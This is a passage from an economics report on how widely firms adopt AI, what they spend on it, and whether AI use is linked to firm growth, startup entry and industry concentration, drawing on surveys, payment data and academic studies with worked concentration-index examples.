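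Ramp's payment data and the survey probably both misstate AI use. Firms that pay for Ramp's software have already shown an interest in new office technology, and a payment counts in Ramp's data even if nobody opened the product in the two weeks the survey asks about. Both problems inflate Ramp's figures, but the figures also leave out AI built into other software, which lowers them. Bonney and colleagues put the survey's response rate at around 10 percent, and Allen found that 10 to 11 percent of respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI.

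Surveys of executives give much higher rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. A US survey cited by Allen gives 78 percent, but it weights each firm by its number of employees, so a company with 10,000 staff counts as much as 1,000 companies with ten. Weighting the Census rates in the table by jobs instead of firms would raise the overall figure from about 23 to 34 percent. The weighted rate is more useful for studying consolidation, because concentration depends on firms' shares of sales and large firms make most sales.

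The Census question changed again in October 2026. Following an executive order, the wording is now "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Kent Applied reports that the first two results under the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change seems to have confused few respondents.

### Adoption is broad and use is shallow

Most firms that use AI do not use it much. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it an average of 1.5 hours a week. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of US firms with AI used it in three or fewer parts of the business, most often sales and marketing. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that the share of businesses using AI, among those with at least ten employees, almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026, while the average number of AI technologies per business rose only from about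 1.4 to 1.6. That count is a crude measure of how heavily firms use AI, since a firm that moves from chat to thousands of agents may still report one technology.

Firm size is linked much more clearly to whether firms adopt AI than to how heavily they use it. Census adoption rates rise with size above 50 employees, and the OpenAI study found that adoption also rises with size among public companies. But in that study use per employee fell with size, and the heaviest spenders among Ramp's customers stand out for their industry and their investors. The evidence on intensity is more limited because it comes from one product at public companies and from one payment company's customers. Both sources would capture little of the AI use at a large bank that runs agents through its own software.

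The best evidence on the largest companies comes from their annual reports. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score what each company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, told regulators about its use of AI. In 2025, 11 percent had AI deeply embedded across the business and another 10 percent had deployed it at production scale, while 18 percent gave no sign of using it. Among technology companies, those with more employees had higher scores, but in other sectors size made no significant difference. The scores depend on what companies disclose, and a firm may leave out AI that it considers unimportant to investors.

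### Whether low spending means a firm cannot pay

At the median level of spending, paying for AI almost certainly doesn't widen the gap between firms. The median is $16.32 per employee a month, a little less than the $20 monthly price of a cheap seat on Claude Team or ChatGPT Business. The table shows what a hypothetical firm with 20 employees and revenue of $200,000 per employee would pay to match each level of spending in Ramp's data.

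| Spending level | Monthly bill for 20 people | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $326 | 0.1% |
| Top 10 percent | $16,020 | 4.8% |
| Top 1 percent | $204,000 | 61% |

Almost any firm with customers could afford the first bill. The second is as large as many small firms' entire profit, so an owner would need good evidence of a return before agreeing to it. Only firms with investors or a product that resells AI could afford the third. Cost can therefore limit which firms spend near the top of the range, but it can't explain why a typical firm spends $16 per employee instead of $100.

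Token prices do not explain why many large companies have been slow to adopt AI. Well over half of US firms with 250 or more employees did not report using AI in the Census survey, though nearly all of them could afford subscriptions for some employees. Four in five S&P 500 companies, which are among the richest firms in the world, had not deployed it at production scale in 2025.

### The reasons firms give

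In Census surveys from September 2023 to February 2024, the most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it did not apply to their business. According to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, 80.9 percent gave this reason. The share may well be lower now, because the surveys were done before AI agents were available and when only about 5 percent of firms used AI.

A British government survey from 2025 gives a fuller list. Technopolis Group, which ran it, reports that 16 percent of UK businesses used AI and 80 percent neither used it nor planned to. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) puts adoption at 36 percent of large businesses and 14 percent of those in the smallest group. It gives these shares for the two leading barriers:

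- 71 percent named a lack of identified need.
- 60 percent named limited AI skills and expertise.

High costs and ethical concerns ranked lower. Among firms already using AI, 54 percent said that limited skills held back wider use, according to Nasstar's *The AI skills gap uncovered*. Nasstar, an IT supplier, calls skills the most common barrier, although lack of need ranks first in Aktagon's figures. The government's *AI Adoption Research* found that only a third of the firms planning to use AI felt ready to do so.

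The answers about skills fit the view that the fixed cost of adoption, including training, matters more than the price of tokens. "No identified need" is harder to interpret, because a roofing company may be right that AI would do little for it, or its owner may never have had time to find out. Cheaper tokens would make no difference in the first case and very little in the second.

Small firms mention cost more often. *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, a 2026 report based on 1,320 micro and small businesses, lists cost first among the barriers, followed by skills and the need for proof that the technology works. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* adds that 21 percent of these firms used AI regularly and only 6 percent had built it into daily work across the business. The 2026 report promotes Tech Hub, a scheme meant to help such firms, which gives its publisher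 a reason to stress obstacles that a scheme can remove. A small business owner may also count the subscription, a consultant's fee or the week it takes to learn the tool as a cost, and only the subscription gets cheaper when token prices fall.

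## Studies of AI use, firm growth and industry concentration

Economists have used the accounts of listed companies, Chinese business registers and corporate card payments to study what happens to the sales of firms that don't buy AI when their rivals do. The clearest evidence that AI helps large firms pull ahead of smaller ones dates from before chatbots, when using AI meant employing specialists to build it.

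### Companies that hired AI specialists, 2010 to 2018

In the 2010s, a company that wanted to predict which loans would not be repaid usually hired people to train a model on its own records. Its main cost was salaries, and it bought no tokens. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured a company's investment in AI by the share of its employees who were AI specialists.

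To identify the specialists, they started with 180 million job adverts. For each of about 15,000 skills, they calculated the share of adverts asking for it that also mentioned AI or one of its main branches. The share was 90 percent for TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models, and 0.3 percent for Microsoft Office. They then searched 535 million people's job histories for the 67 most AI-related terms. They counted an employee as an AI worker if one of the terms appeared in their job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from about that time.

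AI workers' share of staff at listed US companies rose from 0.04 percent in 2007 to 0.29 percent in 2018, though the median company did not increase its share between 2010 and 2018. The companies that did hire AI workers grew faster. The main analysis covers 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector. When a company's share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ) more than its peers', its sales grew about 20 percent more over those eight years, or roughly 2 percent a year. Its workforce grew 18 percent more and its market value 22 percent more.

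The table shows the same comparison for companies of different sizes. The smallest third gained nothing that the researchers could detect.

| Size in 2010, within its sector | Extra sales growth | Extra employment growth | Extra growth in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.1% | −2.1% | 0.8% |
| Middle third | 18.3% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Largest third | 20.4% | 18.2% | 24.2% |

Babina and colleagues explain this pattern by the larger amounts of data that big companies hold. But the middle third did almost as well on sales as the largest third, and leaving out the top 5 percent of companies barely changed the overall result. That looks more like a minimum size at which a team of specialists pays for itself than an advantage that keeps growing with scale. Even the smallest third were publicly traded companies, so the study provides no evidence about a 20-person firm.

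Companies with higher sales or more cash in 2010 later increased their share of AI workers more than other companies did. This fits the argument that access to money determines who can use AI.

The growth came from launching products, rather than from the lower costs that the argument for consolidation usually assumes. Companies that invested in AI registered about 13 percent more trademarks and 23 percent more product patents, but their sales per worker did not change and their costs rose about as fast as their sales. Industries with more AI investment also had 17 percent more growth in total sales among listed companies, which suggests that AI users were not simply taking their competitors' customers.

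### Whether AI hiring caused the growth

Companies that are already growing can afford to hire more AI specialists, so Babina and colleagues checked whether the companies that hired them had been growing faster than others beforehand. They had not, and their sales pulled ahead only two to three years after the hiring. The result also held when the researchers accounted for spending on robots, other information technology and ordinary data analysis.

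Their strongest test uses an instrument, an outside influence that changes how much a company invests in AI but should not affect its growth in any other way. The instrument is the share of a company's technical staff in 2010 who had graduated from universities with many AI researchers before 2010, when few businesses outside technology were interested in the field. When demand for AI took off a few years later, companies with a higher share could hire specialists more easily through their existing contacts.

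In this test, the same increase in AI workers raised sales by 32 percent, employment by 33 percent and market value by 36 percent. These estimates are larger than those from the simple comparison, but the difference is within the margin of error.

The instrument is valid only if the ties affected companies' growth through AI alone. Babina and colleagues controlled for universities' strength in computer science and their general ranking, and found that companies with these ties had not grown faster before 2010. But graduates of the same universities may have brought other skills that became more valuable in the 2010s, such as building online services. The estimate for sales also fell by more than a third after they controlled for each company's earlier growth and home state, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, the study provides better evidence of cause and effect than any other study of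 AI and firm growth discussed here.

### From faster growth to higher concentration

If the largest companies invest more in AI and grow more as a result, concentration should rise. Babina and colleagues tested this across 275 industries. Between 2010 and 2018, in industries where the share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more, the HHI, a measure of concentration, rose by about 120 points more, and the largest company's share of sales rose by 1.4 percentage points more. The Justice Department would treat a 120-point increase from a merger as significant, but this increase happened over eight years. The result is only marginally statistically significant once the researchers control for each industry's size and wages.

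They calculated those figures from listed companies alone. The rise in the HHI was larger when they used census data for 2012 to 2017, which include private firms. They still had to measure AI hiring at listed companies only, and advise caution about the result. The university instrument applies to individual companies, not industries, and they do not claim that AI caused the rise in concentration.

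### The link after 2019

Firooz and colleagues repeated the industry comparison using job adverts and extended it to 2025, adding terms such as "prompt engineering" to capture generative AI jobs. The table shows the additional rise in each measure associated with a one-standard-deviation larger increase in an industry's share of AI adverts.

| Measure | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the HHI | 0.262 | 0.006 (not significant) |
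| Largest company's share of sales | 8.1 points | 0.1 points (not significant) |
| Logarithm of the markup | 0.052 | 0.042 |

A rise of 0.262 in the logarithm of the HHI means the HHI is about 30 percent higher, for example 1,950 instead of 1,500. In the later period, it would be 1,509 instead of 1,500. The margin of error around the later figure runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.08, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop from the earlier figure. The size of the earlier link is much less certain. Firooz and colleagues' estimate for the largest company's share is almost six times that of Babina and colleagues, who studied similar years but used a different measure and covered more industries.

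The fading link fits the model in which concentration rises and then falls as AI spreads, but there are at least three other explanations. Job adverts may have become a poor measure of AI use. In 2015 an insurer could hardly have used AI without advertising an AI job, but one that buys ChatGPT for 5,000 employees today may never advertise one. The effects may also take time to appear. Babina and colleagues found that growth followed AI hiring by two to three years, and AI adverts have grown fastest since 2023, so much of their effect on sales would not have appeared by 2025. The pandemic also shifted sales between large and small companies for reasons unrelated to AI.

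The link to markups is also uncertain. For 2010 to 2018 it is only marginally significant, and it disappears when Firooz and colleagues include industries with fewer than five listed companies. The link for the later period holds with or without those industries. But Firooz and colleagues calculate the markup as sales divided by the cost of goods sold, which usually excludes overheads. If a company with sales of $100 million and production costs of $80 million replaces $10 million of production staff with software recorded as an overhead, its measured markup rises from 1.25 to 1.43, even if the software costs just as much and no price has changed.

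Listed companies are also the wrong sample for detecting whether small firms are losing market share. Suppose three listed companies in an industry sell $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, and 100 private firms sell $3 million each. The HHI is 4,600 among the listed companies and 344 for the whole industry. If the private firms then lose half their sales to the listed companies, which share the gain in proportion to their size, the industry's HHI rises to 1,811 but the HHI among the listed companies stays at 4,600. The result for 2019 to 2025 therefore cannot rule out consolidation in which small private firms lose customers to big ones.

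Firooz and colleagues describe all these results as correlations. They have no instrument comparable to the university one, so something else, such as a shift to online sales that favoured an industry's leader, could have increased both AI hiring and concentration.

### Cheaper computing and easier access to data

Cheaper AI can help large or small firms, depending on which part of it gets cheaper. Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, separate a firm's computing power from its data. In their model, raw data burdens a firm that lacks enough AI to make sense of it. Cheaper computing therefore helps firms that already hold a lot of data, while data that arrives in usable form helps firms with little AI of their own.

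A supermarket chain with 500 million till receipts, for example, gains a great deal from cheaper computing because it can analyse more of them, while a corner shop has little to analyse. But a tool that turns the shop's invoices and emails into a stock list gives its owner the kind of information the chain has had from its analysts for years.

The economists tested the model on data from 2000 to 2023, using two events. In 2006 Amazon launched Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power over the internet. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which are good at making sense of raw text. Firooz and colleagues report that, as the model predicted, cheaper computing raised concentration after the first event and better processing of raw data lowered it after the second. Other things changed in the same years, including the financial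 crisis soon after the first event, so the strength of the evidence depends on how well the study separates their effects.

Other research finds that renting computing power helps small firms. *Cloud technologies, firm growth and industry concentration* (2024), a study of French firms, found that those buying cloud services grew faster in the long run, and smaller firms benefited more than larger ones. Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, studied China after 2013, when the government let in foreign cloud companies and a price war followed. They found that concentration fell in industries that relied more on cloud computing and rose in those that relied more on AI.

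Their explanation is that cloud computing spared firms the fixed cost of servers, but using AI in those years added new fixed costs for data and staff. Lu and colleagues quote average US salaries of $123,039 for a data scientist and $161,138 for a machine learning engineer, which a large company can spread over far more sales than a small one can.

A firm that buys tokens today needs neither employee to get started. The costs of generative AI therefore resemble those of cloud computing in these studies more than those of the AI they examined, which is a reason not to assume that the pattern of the 2010s will repeat. The resemblance weakens when a firm connects a model to its own records or builds agents around them, because it then needs clean data and skilled staff again.

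### What happened to firms that started paying for AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) studied AI that firms buy rather than build. The researchers matched Ramp's payment records for 21,559 US firms with Revelio Labs' headcount estimates, which are based on online professional profiles. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They ranked adopters by AI spending per employee over those months and treated the top third as heavy spenders. They compared adopters with firms in the same spending group that had not yet adopted AI.

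| | Never adopted | Lighter spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median growth in headcount over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Average AI spending per employee per month | none | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Headcount change linked to adoption | – | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |

The 10.2 percent increase in headcount is an average over the first two years. Entry-level jobs at the heavy spenders grew slightly more, by 12 percent. Headcount was about 2 percent higher after three months and 21 percent higher after a year.

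The heavy AI spenders in *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) typically spent a modest amount, about $30 per employee per month at first and more later. The minimum for joining the group must have been lower than its average of $33.67, which comes to about $900 a month for a firm of 27 people. If spending at that level does make a firm grow, few firms are missing out because they cannot afford the tokens.

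Ranking firms by spending per employee also almost automatically places small firms near the top. A firm with five employees that spends only the $100 minimum pays $20 per employee, seven times the average among the lighter spenders. A firm with 193 employees would have to spend nearly $3,900 a month to match it. But under 15 percent of firms with fewer than ten employees adopted AI at all, compared with about 40 percent of those with 250 or more.

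Kharazian suggests that AI lowers a small firm's fixed costs by doing work it has no department for, which would tend to reduce consolidation. The study measures employees rather than sales, but suppose sales follow the same pattern in a market where the leader holds 40 percent and sixty small firms hold 1 percent each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 1,660. If twenty of the small firms grow by 10 percent and the other firms' sales stay the same, it falls to 1,600. If only the leader grows by 10 percent, as the results for the 2010s would suggest, it rises to 1,845.

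### Whether AI spending caused the hiring

The simplest comparison, between adopters and firms that never bought AI, is misleading because the two groups were already diverging before adoption. The gap between them was statistically significant in eight of the eleven earlier months that the researchers checked. This comparison gives an even larger gain for heavy spenders, 12.6 percent.

This is why they preferred to compare adopters with firms that adopted later. That comparison removes most of the earlier gap, but for the headcount of heavy spenders, three of the eleven months still show a significant difference. If the months were independent, chance would produce about one such month in twenty. They are not independent, so three could still be a coincidence, but the heavy spenders may already have been pulling ahead.

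More seriously, something else, such as venture funding, may have caused both the AI spending and the hiring. About 34 percent of adopters had venture capital, compared with 9.5 percent of firms that never adopted, and Kharazian reports that knowing a company's investors predicts its AI use better than knowing its sector. Suppose a start-up raises $5 million in March, buys a coding agent for its engineers in April and hires ten people over the next year. The study would record adoption followed by growth even if the agent had been useless. Comparing early adopters with later ones does not solve this if the later adopters also raise their money later.

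The size of the estimates is another reason for doubt. After two years, heavy spenders had 57 percent more employees than the comparison implies they would have had without AI, a large effect for spending that started at about $400 per employee a year. The figure has a wide margin of error and relies on the few firms that adopted AI early enough for the researchers to follow them for two years.

When the researchers split the sample by sector, the gain for heavy spenders was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. There it was 13.4 percent, with no sign of a difference before adoption. In finance, manufacturing and consumer services, the estimates were close to zero or too imprecise to interpret. AI may have helped software companies grow, since they use coding agents the most. But the study provides no evidence that AI spending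 helps a retailer or restaurant outgrow its competitors.

### Closures and mergers

In the argument for consolidation, firms that lose sales eventually shrink, close or sell up. Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on firms closing or selling up, because they use China's business register, which records every firm that opens or closes, including very small ones. They compared 89 broad industries from 2007 to 2018, before and after the fall in computing prices.

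In industries more exposed to AI, about as many new firms opened as elsewhere, but fewer existing firms closed or became targets for a takeover. Firm size made a large difference:

- Small firms became more likely to close.
- Medium-sized and large firms became less likely to close.
- Large firms became less likely to sell to another company, and only they found it easier to raise money from investors.

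Concentration rose in these industries because small firms closed and large ones lasted longer, even as mergers became rarer. Cloud computing instead lowered concentration in industries that relied on it, where more firms opened, more closed and more were sold. A rise in closures alone is therefore not a sign that a market is consolidating.

The study does not measure what any firm spent on AI. Chinese firms must register a description of their business, and Lu and colleagues counted how many in each industry used certain AI terms in 2012. This identifies industries with many AI businesses, which may differ from the industries where ordinary firms buy AI. The government began promoting both AI and cloud computing in 2013, so the researchers cannot fully separate the effect of cheaper computing from that of the new policies. The data end four years before ChatGPT's release.

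The American studies measure company growth and can miss companies that fail. Babina and colleagues' sample included 1,993 companies outside technology with enough data in 2010, but only 1,472 of them still reported sales and employees in 2018. The main comparison leaves out the rest, whether they failed, went private or were sold to a competitor. A company's accounts also include the sales of businesses it has bought, so some of the growth linked to AI may come from acquisitions.

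A firm drops out of the Ramp study's data in any month when it has fewer than five employees or spends less than $5,000 through Ramp. Suppose 100 heavy spenders have 20 employees each, and over two years 90 of them grow to 23 while the other ten close. The survivors have grown by 15 percent, but the whole group employs only 3.5 percent more people. The comparison firms can't be used to estimate how many would have closed anyway, because each had to survive long enough to adopt AI later.

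None of these studies tracks whether firms' AI spending is related to their later closure or sale. Researchers could match Ramp's payment records with state business registrations to see whether the firms that spend little on AI are the ones that disappear.

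## Studies of new and small firms

If a market loses small firms but gains new ones just as fast, it may not become more concentrated. In 2026, several groups of economists found that generative AI had led to more new firms in the United States, most of them very small. There is much less evidence on how many of these firms last, or how many customers they take from larger ones.

### Where new firms appeared

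Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, compared industries that could use generative AI a great deal with industries that could not. They measured this with Anthropic's records of what people used Claude for in December 2024, which cover about 19,000 work tasks. They combined the tasks into 923 occupations, and then the occupations into industries:

exposure of an industry = sum, over its occupations, of (share of the industry's jobs × exposure of the occupation)

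If a fifth of an industry's employees are programmers with an exposure of 0.3 and the other jobs have none, the industry scores 0.06. Software and other IT industries had the highest scores, while mining and delivery services had some of the lowest.

The economists then split industries at the median score and counted new single-location firms in a commercial register of US businesses from 2020 to 2024. After 2022, the number of new firms rose over 20 percent more in the exposed half, with a wide margin of error of roughly 4 to 47 percent. Business applications to the tax authority rose only 3.8 percent more in exposed sectors, but those figures are grouped into about 20 broad sectors, which blurs differences between industries.

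The median split also classes many industries that made little use of Claude as exposed. The median score was 0.004, and half of the industries above it scored less than 0.008. But the results were similar when Bena and colleagues measured exposure with data from Microsoft's Copilot, and when they let the industries that the pandemic hit hardest follow their own trends.

The extra firms appeared mostly where founders have trouble raising money. The exposed industries saw no detectable extra entry in California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital, and the whole increase came from other states. It also came from counties that did not already specialise in the industry, which suggests that AI replaced some of the expertise that founders used to find only in established centres. This is evidence against the idea that only well-funded firms can afford to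 start using AI.

Entry rose among firms that started with fewer employees than was typical for their industry, but the number of larger entrants did not change significantly. In a separate sample of 42,537 startups, those in fields exposed to AI had nearly 25 percent fewer employees at the end of their first year, against an average of 4.6, and their staff covered fewer occupations. Cai and colleagues found a much weaker effect in China, where new firms in areas with a record of AI patents had executive teams about 0.8 percent smaller after ChatGPT's release, a fall of 0.016 from an average of two people.

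Many of the American entrants sell AI products and depend on model suppliers. Bena and colleagues classified startups as AI-native if their product relies on generative AI. Of these startups, 43.8 percent depended heavily on outside models and only 5.2 percent had low dependence. A rise in token prices or a loss of access would therefore hurt many of these firms at once.

### Startups that existed before ChatGPT

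Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They calculated the share of each startup's employee tasks that generative AI could do, based on the jobs the startup had just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They used jobs from before the release so that the shares could not reflect hiring in response to ChatGPT. They then compared startups with higher and lower shares in the same industry and state through 2025.

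The table shows the estimated changes for a startup whose every task is exposed to AI, relative to the average before ChatGPT.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of employees | −7.5% |
| Rate at which employees leave | +25% |
| Code contributions on GitHub | +64% |
| Chance of being in the top fifth by sales | +25% |
| Chance of being in the top fifth by sales per employee | +20% |
| Chance of raising venture capital | +21% |
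| Total capital raised | +50% |

Startups are unlikely to be fully exposed. At the average exposure of 31 percent, the estimated fall in employees is about 2.4 percent, or one job in a startup of 40 people. The cuts mainly affected junior staff and people who carry out work rather than manage it. About half of those who left were out of work for around six months.

The sales results matter most for consolidation, but they are weaker than the staffing results. Gupta and colleagues could match only 45 percent of the startups to sales records, and they describe the productivity measures as noisy. They also measured rank, so when one startup enters the top fifth, another drops out. The result therefore shows that exposed startups overtook other startups, but not that startups as a group took sales from established companies.

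Founders' technical skill seems to have mattered more than funding. Among startups fully exposed to AI, those whose founders had a computer science degree cut employment by about 19 percent, compared with 3 to 5 percent for those with non-technical founders. Having raised venture capital before ChatGPT's release made no clear difference. Founders who could program apparently knew how to reorganise work around AI, which many richer companies had not yet learned to do.

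Gupta and colleagues also found more entry, though less than Bena and colleagues did. They defined a market as one industry in one state. In markets more exposed to AI, about 6 percent more startups formed each quarter after ChatGPT's release, and the new ones were 7 percent smaller. The total number of active startups rose by about 1 percent, and jobs at new startups roughly offset job cuts at older ones. Venture capital firms with portfolios in exposed markets also made about 8 percent more first investments, which were about 12 percent smaller.

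### Startups built around AI

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studies startups from Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains young companies, and a wider set of venture-backed firms. It compares AI-native firms with others in the same industry founded at about the same time. In the Y Combinator group, the AI-native firms had 25 percent fewer employees. Engineers made up a 13 percent larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent smaller. Their hierarchies were typically half a seniority level flatter.

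According to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, AI-native firms in the wider sample had only 12 percent fewer employees than other firms but were worth 76 percent more per employee. If total valuations were equal, the smaller staff would produce a gap of only about 14 percent per employee, so most of the difference comes from higher valuations. Investors may be right about those firms, but a valuation is a forecast and does not show that a firm has taken customers from its competitors.

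Their finding most relevant to token costs is that a firm's staff size was linked to how it used AI. Job adverts at AI-native firms named tools such as GitHub Copilot about 2.6 times as often as adverts elsewhere, but mentioning the tools did not predict a smaller staff once the researchers allowed for other differences. Building AI into the product predicted about ten fewer employees. An accounting start-up that gives its staff chatbots, for example, works much like its rivals, while one that sells AI software to chase unpaid invoices can serve many more customers with the same team.

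Flat-rate plans do not cover the tokens used by a product built on AI, so the firm's AI bill rises with its sales, like a manufacturer's bill for materials. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, a short post from Carta, reports that AI-native startups now spend as much as before or more, with spending shifting from payroll to tokens, so a small staff does not mean that a firm needs little money.

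These comparisons do not show that AI made the firms lean, because founders who prefer small teams may also prefer to sell AI. The experiment on 515 startups in *Mapping AI into Production* tests cause and effect better. Kim and Koning still warn that firms that adopt AI early may learn faster and pull further ahead, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*.

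### A premium law firm and its cheaper rival

A company that can easily afford AI may gain little from it if its customers do not want it to use AI. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, built a model of this for legal services. In their model, a client with a legal matter worth v chooses between a premium firm that charges p and a cheaper rival that charges r. The client picks the premium firm if

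v × (k_H − k_L) + η ≥ p − r

where k_H and k_L are the chances of a good result at the premium firm and at its rival, and η is the value of the client's existing relationship with the premium firm. The client also decides whether its lawyers may use AI, and allows it if

b − ρ × v ≥ 0

Here b is the benefit the client expects from AI, and ρ × v is the expected loss from a mistake or leak, which grows with the value of the matter.

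Suppose the premium firm has a 95 percent chance of success, its rival has 90 percent, and the premium firm charges $300,000 more. A client with no existing relationship pays the extra only if the matter is worth at least $6 million. If using AI brings a benefit of $20,000 and an expected loss of 0.5 percent of the matter's value, clients allow it only on matters worth up to $4 million. The premium firm therefore wins only matters on which it may not use AI, while the rival can use AI on all of its matters below $4 million. The premium firm would have no reason to adopt AI even if it could afford any token bill.

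This lowers a, the share of revenue that goes on work AI can assist with, in the break-even formula from the model of adoption. The firm in that example needed revenue of $3.75 million to justify a fixed cost of $150,000. If clients ruled out AI on nine-tenths of the work, it would need $37.5 million. A law firm with revenue of $30 million would then not adopt AI, while an unrestricted rival with $5 million would adopt it and gain $50,000 a year.

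The model also predicts that the premium firm may raise its prices as it loses work. If it does not use AI itself, its most profitable price is

price = marginal cost + 1 ÷ λ

where λ is the average price sensitivity of the work it does. Suppose restricted work has a sensitivity of 0.002, flexible work has 0.005, and an hour costs the firm $600. If its hours are split evenly between the two, λ is 0.0035 and the price is $886. If a rival with AI takes enough of the flexible work to leave a mix of 80 to 20, λ falls to 0.0026 and the price rises to $985. The markup goes from 1.48 to 1.64, yet the firm has fewer clients and makes less profit than before. Rising markups among an industry's richest firms can therefore be a sign that smaller rivals are winning work.

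### What happened in the legal market

American law firms showed some of this pattern in 2025. Revenue at the 100 largest firms grew 13 percent, while billable hours rose only 0.1 percent at the 50 of them for which Zhang and colleagues had data. Rates at the largest firms rose about 9 percent. Hours at midsize firms grew roughly 5 percent in the second half of the year, as corporate clients sent more routine work to lawyers who charge about $600 an hour instead of $1,000 or more.

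Suppose premium firms sell 100 hours at $1,000 an hour and midsize firms sell 100 hours at $600 an hour. If hours grow at these rates, and premium firms raise prices by 9 percent while midsize firms raise them by 7.3 percent, the average for the whole market, the premium firms' share of hours falls from 50 to 48.8 percent and their share of revenue falls from 62.5 to 61.7 percent. Without the price rises, their share of revenue would have fallen to 61.4 percent. In a measure based on sales, such as the HHI, higher prices therefore hide about a third of the shift.

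Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the shift to AI, since clients were already moving work to cheaper firms well before ChatGPT. Their evidence on which firms use AI is limited. Among 41 large firms, those that their junior lawyers rated highest for AI integration earned $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the lowest-rated group. That fits the prediction that cheaper firms have more reason to adopt AI. But the top-rated firms were also larger, averaging about 2,030 lawyers compared with 1,410, so the study does not show that a ten-lawyer practice can do the same. The result also depends on the assumption that the clients who forbid AI are those with the most valuable matters, which the researchers did not test.

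Small practices may face more competition from their own clients. In the 2025 fiscal year, someone had no lawyer in 16.8 percent of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, up from between 9.5 and 12.1 percent over nearly two decades. But household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, so many of these people may never have planned to hire a lawyer. Companies did not bring noticeably more legal work in-house. The study's three authors work for micro1, which publishes tests of legal AI, though their findings on courts and law firms do not rely on those tests.

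### How entry and concentration can rise together

The HHI depends on both the number of firms and how unequal they are:

HHI = 10,000 × (1 + V²) ÷ N

where N is the number of firms and V is the standard deviation of their sales divided by the average. More firms lower the index if they are about the same size as the others. A crowd of tiny newcomers raises N, but it also raises V, because the leader is now far larger than the average firm.

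Suppose one marketing agency has 30 percent of a market and seven others have 10 percent each, so the HHI is 1,600. AI then lets 200 one-person agencies open, and together they take 10 percent of sales. The leader also uses AI well and grows to 36 percent, while the seven middle-sized agencies shrink to about 7.7 percent each. The number of firms rises from 8 to 208, the HHI rises to 1,713, and V rises from 0.53 to 5.9. No firm has closed or merged, and someone who counted only new firms would conclude that the market had become more competitive.

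Acquisitions can reverse the effect of new firms entering a market, even when those firms succeed. When two firms merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their market shares. If one of the new agencies reached 5 percent and the leader, with 36 percent, bought it, the HHI would rise by 2 × 36 × 5, or 360 points, far above the 100 points that US competition authorities consider significant. If the leader bought the same agency at its original share of 0.05 percent, the HHI would rise by less than 4 points, so the purchase would look harmless even though it removed a firm that might have become a serious rival.

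However, a new firm with few employees can win a large share of sales, so the headcounts that Bena and colleagues used may understate the threat that new firms pose to large ones.

### Evidence on survival and market share

The closest thing to survival data comes from Product Hunt, a website where people launch new software products. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) covers 160,143 launches. The annual number rose by 40 percent between 2022 and 2023, from 29,326 to 41,169, and most of the growth came from people working alone. After ChatGPT's release, 97 percent of solo launches had no update on the site within a year, compared with 95.1 percent before. These figures don't show how many products failed, because a product can keep selling without a new post on Product Hunt.

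Teams' share of the ten highest-ranked products each day rose from 50 to 53 percent, even as their share of all launches fell by two percentage points. The gains went mostly to teams of more than three people. The ranking depends on votes and comments at launch, so it measures early interest, not sales. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI lets one person match a company.

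Higher entry adds competitors only if enough of the new firms survive. If AI raises the number of new firms in an industry from 100 to 120, but the share that last three years falls from 60 to 50 percent, the industry ends up with 60 survivors either way. Neither Bena and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues report survival rates in their main results, although both used sources that could help measure them. Bena and colleagues used the Census Bureau's figures on closures, but only to adjust for the pandemic. Gupta and colleagues used Crunchbase, which records acquisitions. Firms that opened in early 2023 are now more than three years old, so researchers could compare their closure and acquisition rates with those of firms that opened in 2018 or 2019.

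Market share is harder to measure because most small firms do not publish their sales. The closest evidence is the sales ranking in the startup panel, which leaves out established companies, and law firm revenue, which leaves out nearly all small practices. A proper test would need the annual sales of every firm in a market starting before 2022, each firm's spending on AI, and the buyer's name whenever a firm is sold. Tax records contain the sales data, and payment companies such as Ramp have some of the spending data. With both, researchers could see whether customers who left a small firm went to a newcomer or to the market leader.

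## Experiments that gave firms AI

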